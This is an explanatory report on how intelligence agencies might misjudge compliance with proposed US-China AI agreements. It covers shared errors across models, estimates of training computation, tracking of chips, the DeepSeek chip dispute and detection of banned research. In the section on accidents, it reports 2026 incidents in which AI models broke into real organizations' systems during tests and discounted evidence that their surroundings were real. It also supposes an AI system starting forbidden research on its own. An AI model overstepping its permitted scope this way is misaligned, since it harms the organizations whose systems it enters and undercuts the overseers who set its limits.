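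The IAEA workshop warned that language models also produce plausible answers that are completely wrong. Models have improved considerably since then, but an analyst still needs to be able to trace a claim to its source. The workshop summary describes systems that retrieve documents and attach references to their answers. The references make claims easier to check, but someone has to open the documents to do so.

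### Several agencies, one model

Before the Iraq war, several intelligence services could rely on the same informant and mistake their agreement for confirmation. Agencies that use the same language model could make this mistake even if their analysts never discussed the case. If the model misreads a technical term in an intercepted message, each agency may report the same false finding as its own.

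A model may also repeat an agency's old mistakes. The NGA has started training commercial models on its past reports, according to MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says* (2025). This should teach the models specialist knowledge. But a model trained on the 1990s reports about Iraq would probably have linked obstruction with hidden weapons, and analysts in 2002 could have mistaken its answer for an independent second opinion.

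Using several models reduces this risk only if they make different mistakes. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes AI agents that tested one hypothesis on the same data, using methods they chose themselves. The agents ran on four language models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. Models from one developer may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes, so these four may provide fewer than four independent opinions.

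An agency can measure how often two models make the same mistakes by testing them on cases with known answers. If each model is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. If both are wrong in 8%, the second model adds very little. Even models with independent errors will be wrong together if they are all given the same fabricated report.

Ellis said the CIA wants to use several suppliers so that no single company can constrain its work. Using several suppliers could also reduce shared errors, unless agencies all use the same model for the same question.

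### Which working arrangements have been tested?

At Euratom, software selects footage and inspectors decide what it means. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues report that the nuclear inspectorates tested this arrangement in a validation campaign. The campaign covered the narrow task of noticing relevant activity, which is much easier to test than a judgment that a state has broken a rule.

Analysts could also record their own answer before they see a tool's, as participants did in the aircraft experiment. Managers could then see when the tool had changed someone's mind and whether the change was an improvement. But the experiment did not compare this order with showing the advice first, so it is not evidence that answering first reduces bias.

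US agencies have adopted other protections without waiting for such evidence. Under ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), intelligence staff remain responsible for conclusions they draw with AI and must be able to reject its findings. Agencies must audit their models and list them in a central registry, which could help reveal when several agencies have relied on the same model. They must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data, unless security or operational needs prevent it. Such a notice might lead readers to check weak findings, but the Israeli results suggest that it might also make them distrust sound ones.

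The CIA's AI coworkers are still mostly a plan. The agency could test them the way researchers tested ACH, by giving the tool to a random half of a group of analysts and having the whole group judge cases with known answers. The cases should include some in which the tool fails to flag a real violation and some in which the analyst asks it a question that assumes the wrong answer.

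## Which of these errors would judgments about AI agreements be most prone to?

No treaty limits how capable an AI system a country may build, so no government has yet had to judge whether another is breaking one. Anyone predicting the errors has to start from the rules people have proposed and the evidence a foreign intelligence agency could collect.

### Existing commitments and proposed rules

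President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, ended a summit in Washington in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). Their governments did agree to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

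The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same gathering.

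Researchers have proposed much stricter rules. The most detailed draft treaty is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft includes versions of three rules that make useful test cases: a cap on the computation used to train a model, a duty to declare data centres, and a ban on certain research.

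| Rule | What national intelligence could observe | What analysts would have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training computation | Large data centres, their power supply, purchases of chips | How many chips worked on one model, how efficiently and for how long |
| Duty to declare data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment, shipments of chips | Whether an undeclared building holds AI chips, and who uses them |
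| Ban on certain research | Hiring, publications, some private communications | What an experiment was for, and whether the government knew about it |

Governments could combine national intelligence with other ways of checking compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence activities. A government can use intelligence without the other side's permission, but Baker and colleagues consider its effectiveness unclear and warn that third parties would find it hard to check. The chip-based layers would give more precise answers, but developers have yet to build or properly test many of them, so governments that signed an agreement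 soon would have to rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

### Estimating a training run

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to build a model. An outsider without the company's records can estimate it by multiplying four quantities:

chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose photographs and purchase records suggest that a data centre has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. This is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, which specialists use as a standard unit. If the chips run at 40% utilization for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the total is:

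20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

This would be lawful under a cap of 10²⁶. But the analysts would know the chips, utilization and time only roughly:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 15,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Utilization | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Total operations | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

The plausible totals fall on both sides of the cap, but if every value in each range is equally likely and the three inputs are independent, the run has only about an 8% chance of exceeding it. An analyst who chose the most threatening value for each input would report a run 60% over the cap.

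Better photographs would help with only one of the three inputs, the number of chips. To learn the utilization and the length of the run, an agency would probably need a human source, intercepted messages or access to the company's systems.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provided a rare check on outside estimates of training computation. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that public estimates for its Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

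At least one outside estimator then revised his figures. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov lowered his guess of the hardware used for one group of Claude models from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. He had guessed that the models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now thinks that several of them were probably below 10²⁶. If so, a government using his earlier figure to enforce a 10²⁶ cap would have accused a company that was complying.

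Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the company's 2026 models, and Nesov thinks the strongest ones may have used more. The figures also come from the company. Even so, the errors seem to have gone mainly in one direction, as they did when American officials overestimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests, so averaging several public estimates would not have corrected them.

### A shrinking target

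If companies need less computation than outsiders thought, as Kaplan's statement suggests, a hidden project that violates an agreement could be smaller too, and so easier to miss. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

Other estimates differ widely. A discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* mentions falls of 16 to 26 times a year in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. One participant thought this overstated progress in algorithms but that threefold was too low. The choice of estimate makes a great difference to the size of project that analysts should look for. The table gives the number of H100s that a developer would need to match, in 90 days at 40% utilization, a model that takes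 10²⁶ operations today:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 32,000 | 11,000 | 3,600 |
| 6-fold | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| 16-fold | 32,000 | 2,000 | 130 |

A country could therefore stay under a fixed cap and still build, within two years, a model as capable as those the cap was meant to prevent. Analysts who correctly reported compliance might falsely reassure their government. A successful ban on research would slow these gains, which is one reason the draft treaty combines the ban with a cap. The treaty's cap is also much stricter, at 10²⁴ operations, and governments could change it later.

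### Looking for undeclared chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. A secret data centre may be hard to detect, and a violator could also spread a training run across many small sites. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could track the chips from the factory.

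The draft treaty would allow no more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilization, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the treaty's cap, so a violator would need about 320 to reach it in 90 days. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, 320 chips need less than half a megawatt, while the 20,000-chip data centre needs 28 megawatts. A satellite might reveal the larger site, but the smaller one would probably look like an ordinary office or factory.

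Tracking chips also creates an accounting problem. Suppose analysts estimate that a country has acquired a million chips, give or take 50,000, and the country declares 960,000. The missing 40,000 could be in a hidden data centre, where they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 72 days. They could also be broken or still in warehouses, or they might never have existed, since the gap is within the margin of error. American agencies faced a similar gap in Iraq's accounts of its chemical weapons and treated it as evidence of a stockpile.

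Companies could also log what each chip does, so that inspectors could check for unexplained computing time. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such logs to verify a slowdown in AI development. They conclude that basic logs would not withstand deliberate cheating, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million chips, a 6% error equals the work of 60,000 chips, nearly twice as many as would be needed to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Such auditing could show whether a company had broadly changed how it used its chips, but it might miss a single forbidden run.

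### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

Outsiders have already argued about how many chips the Chinese company DeepSeek has. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100, to comply with American export rules, which allowed its sale to China until October 2023. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not discuss them because of those rules.

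An outsider can partly check DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million chip-hours. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses at each step) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the H800's top speed with ordinary 16-bit numbers, 2.8 million chip-hours allow for about 10²⁵ operations, so the chips would have run at 33% of that speed, which is plausible. Outsiders could confirm the model's size because DeepSeek published it, but only the company knew how much text it had used, so the check shows that the figures are consistent but can't confirm that they are true.

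DeepSeek's and Wang's numbers could both have been roughly right, because DeepSeek was describing one training run and Wang was describing everything the company owned. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought only some 10,000 were H100s, another 10,000 were H800s, and most of the rest were H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia could then sell to China. An H20 performs about 15% as many operations per second as an H100. In 90 days at 40% utilization, 50,000 H100s could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, while SemiAnalysis's mixture could perform only about 8 × 10²⁵. Two analysts who agreed on the number of chips could therefore disagree about whether the company was able to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ operations in that time.

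In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of Nvidia's H100 chips and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither side published enough evidence to settle the matter, and both had an interest in the answer, because Washington was defending its export controls and Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China.

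The dispute mattered much more for compliance with some rules than with others. The V3 run would have been lawful under a 10²⁶ cap even if DeepSeek had used ten times the computation it reported. But a secret stock of H100s would have been a serious breach of a duty to declare chips. An analyst who reported only that DeepSeek was "hiding chips" would have left readers to guess which kind of rule it might have broken.

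### Detecting forbidden research

Intelligence agencies would find a research ban the hardest of the three rules to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Scher considers a cluster this small effectively undetectable. It would also be below the draft treaty's limit of 16, so researchers could own it lawfully and would break the rule only by using it for banned research.

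Scher lists 28 ways of checking or supporting compliance, including whistleblowers, searches, interviews and automated review of computer code. These might work better than satellites because relatively few people can advance frontier AI, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands by his estimate. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers need more chips to find out which ones are useful. A hidden project might therefore become easier to detect as it became more important.

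AI systems may do most AI research by the time a treaty exists. Scher notes that anyone can copy an AI system, and that AI systems are considerably harder to detect than human researchers. But governments could monitor AI systems closely without violating anyone's privacy or rights at work.

### A ranking of the likely errors

The ranking below is inferred from past arms control cases and proposals for verifying AI rules, and there are no findings under AI treaties to test it against. It ranks the errors by how often they would probably lead to a false or misleading judgment, not by how much harm each would do.

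| Rank | Source of error | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unclear terms | False positives and false negatives |
| 2 | Worst-case assumptions about hidden projects | Mostly false positives |
| 3 | Missing small or distributed efforts | False negatives |
| 4 | No record of past cases | Estimates too high or too low |
| 5 | Mistaking an accident or unauthorized act for state policy | A real event with the wrong intent attached |
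| 6 | Agencies or companies with a stake in the answer | Whatever suits them |
| 7 | Mirror imaging | False positives and false negatives |

#### Unclear terms

Unclear wording ranks first because it would affect all three rules and better intelligence would not fix it. The number of operations in a training run depends on how the treaty counts them. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. If the company in the earlier example used 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, its total would double to about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the cap.

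Negotiators would also have to decide which stages of training count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues that a single total can underestimate a model's abilities, because computation spent on training it to reason may improve them far more than the same amount of initial training. A duty to declare data centres would need to cover rented ones. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American owner, the treaty would have to specify which of the three governments must declare them. The superpowers had a similar dispute over whether Soviet-made missiles in East Germany still belonged to the Soviet Union.

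The current understandings between Washington and Beijing are already ambiguous. Bessent said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that selected a minor target by itself would violate the first standard but perhaps not the second. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. A later ban on "super intelligence" could then apply to every chatbot or to no existing system.

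Negotiators can, however, define terms much better in a treaty than leaders do at a summit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that inspectors could check. If negotiators succeeded, unclear terms would rank several places lower for the cap and the declarations. They would probably remain a serious problem for the research ban, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

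#### Worst-case assumptions about hidden projects

Analysts would have good reason to fear a secret project, and they could rarely prove that none existed. Since some AI research is effectively undetectable, a suspicious analyst could always explain why nobody had found a secret project. But that explanation fits some kinds of project better than others.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country has a large hidden data centre and a 5% chance that it has a small hidden laboratory. If each existed, intelligence agencies would find signs of the data centre 70% of the time and of the laboratory 10% of the time, with no false alarms. If a search finds nothing, the chance of the data centre falls to 1.6%, while the chance of the laboratory falls only to 4.5%. An analyst who reasoned that "AI projects are easy to hide" might leave both estimates at 5%, and so overestimate the chance of the data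 centre, the more dangerous of the two, about threefold.

Inspection rules could make this mistake worse. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty's members could presume that a country which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. A government might refuse access to protect trade secrets or military systems, and Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even though he had no banned weapons to hide. Baker and colleagues also mention treating the refusal itself as a procedural violation, which is safer because governments can punish obstruction without claiming to know the reason for it.

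The best argument against worrying about this error is that a hidden superintelligence project could be catastrophic, so governments should respond even if the probability is low. They may well be right to demand an inspection when the probability is 5%, but analysts should still report it as 5%.

#### Small and distributed efforts

Missing a project that violates the agreement could do more harm than any other error on the list. It ranks below worst-case assumptions only because it requires an actual violation, while analysts can suspect an innocent country at any time. For the research ban alone, missed violations would probably rank first.

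Iraq ran its enrichment programme partly next door to international inspectors, and the programme needed large buildings, magnets and a great deal of electricity. But a violator of an AI treaty might need only a few hundred chips and internet access. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to use distributed training if governments ban large runs. Analysts who watched only the biggest data centres would then miss the violation.

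Small projects may matter less than this suggests, though. A distributed run is harder to coordinate, and its organizers still need chips, money and skilled people. A slow project might also do little harm before somebody reported it. These are good reasons to accept some misses, if analysts keep updating their estimate of how much a small project can achieve. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, an estimate that was correct today would be 36 times too low in two years.

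#### No record of past cases

Analysts of AI treaties would have no known violations to learn from, whereas analysts of nuclear tests could compare a new tremor with hundreds of known explosions. They would not know how common cheating was or how often a suspicious purchase of chips was innocent. In the first years of a treaty, they could defend a base rate of cheating of 1% or 20%, and the choice could decide whether the same evidence justified an accusation. They might choose the rate that suited their existing beliefs.

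The lack of a record ranks below the first three problems because governments can partly make up for it. They can borrow violation rates from similar situations, such as chip smuggling or broken promises by AI companies. They can also create cases where the truth is known. For example, two governments could each train a model in a monitored data centre without telling the other how much computation it used, then compare the other side's estimate with the true figure. Joint measurements of explosions in 1988 helped to settle the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests in a similar way. Such exercises would improve estimates of computation, but not of how often countries cheat.

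#### Accidents and unauthorized acts

In 2026 several AI companies caused incidents that an outsider could easily have mistaken for attacks. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

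A foreign intelligence service that traced one of these intrusions could have correctly identified the event and the company but wrongly concluded that Washington had ordered it. The same mistake could happen under an AI treaty if a company broke the cap without telling its government, or if an AI system began a forbidden experiment on its own. The state might still be in breach, since the draft treaty would require each government to prevent banned research as well as prohibit it. But a government's failure to supervise a company would call for a different response than a decision to cheat.

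This error ranks fifth because the companies disclosed the 2026 incidents, and the planned channel between Washington and Beijing could allow quick explanations. A government could also order a forbidden run and then blame a company or a faulty model. Analysts could look at what the government did next. An innocent government would have more reason to stop the activity, share the records and punish the company, although it might hesitate to share the records if the same computers held military secrets.

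#### Agencies and companies with a stake

Governments would depend on AI companies for much of their technical knowledge, and those companies compete with the laboratories they would be helping to judge. An American company might gain if Washington believed a Chinese rival was cheating, because officials might then relax the rules at home. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists in Congress have already argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Officials have interests too. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the rivalry and accusations of AI theft surrounding the current talks.

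Companies are also the best source on their own work, and an interested party can be right. Without Kaplan's statement, outsiders might still think that most Claude models took more computation than they did. Governments can reduce the risk by checking companies' claims. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators from several organizations access to its internal systems and data. Companies also have conflicting interests, which makes it harder for all of them to mislead analysts in the same direction. This problem would rank higher if one company supplied both the evidence and the experts who interpreted it.

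#### Mirror imaging

American analysts might assume that China is racing towards superintelligence because some American companies are, and therefore see every large data centre as part of that race. Chinese analysts might assume that Washington controls its AI companies as closely as Beijing could control its own, and therefore mistake a company's decision for government policy. Analysts could also miss a violation because they expect a rival to use the most efficient method. Iraq chose a way of enriching uranium that American experts had dismissed as obsolete, and a country short of advanced chips might likewise accept a slow training run on older ones.

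Mirror imaging ranks last because analysts have more information about foreign AI developers than they had about Iraq's weapons scientists. Chinese companies publish research papers and release models that anyone can examine, and the two governments are at least talking about AI. But that openness might not last under a treaty. If a government moved its most advanced work into secret laboratories, analysts would know much less about its aims and would be more likely to assume that it reasons as their own government does.
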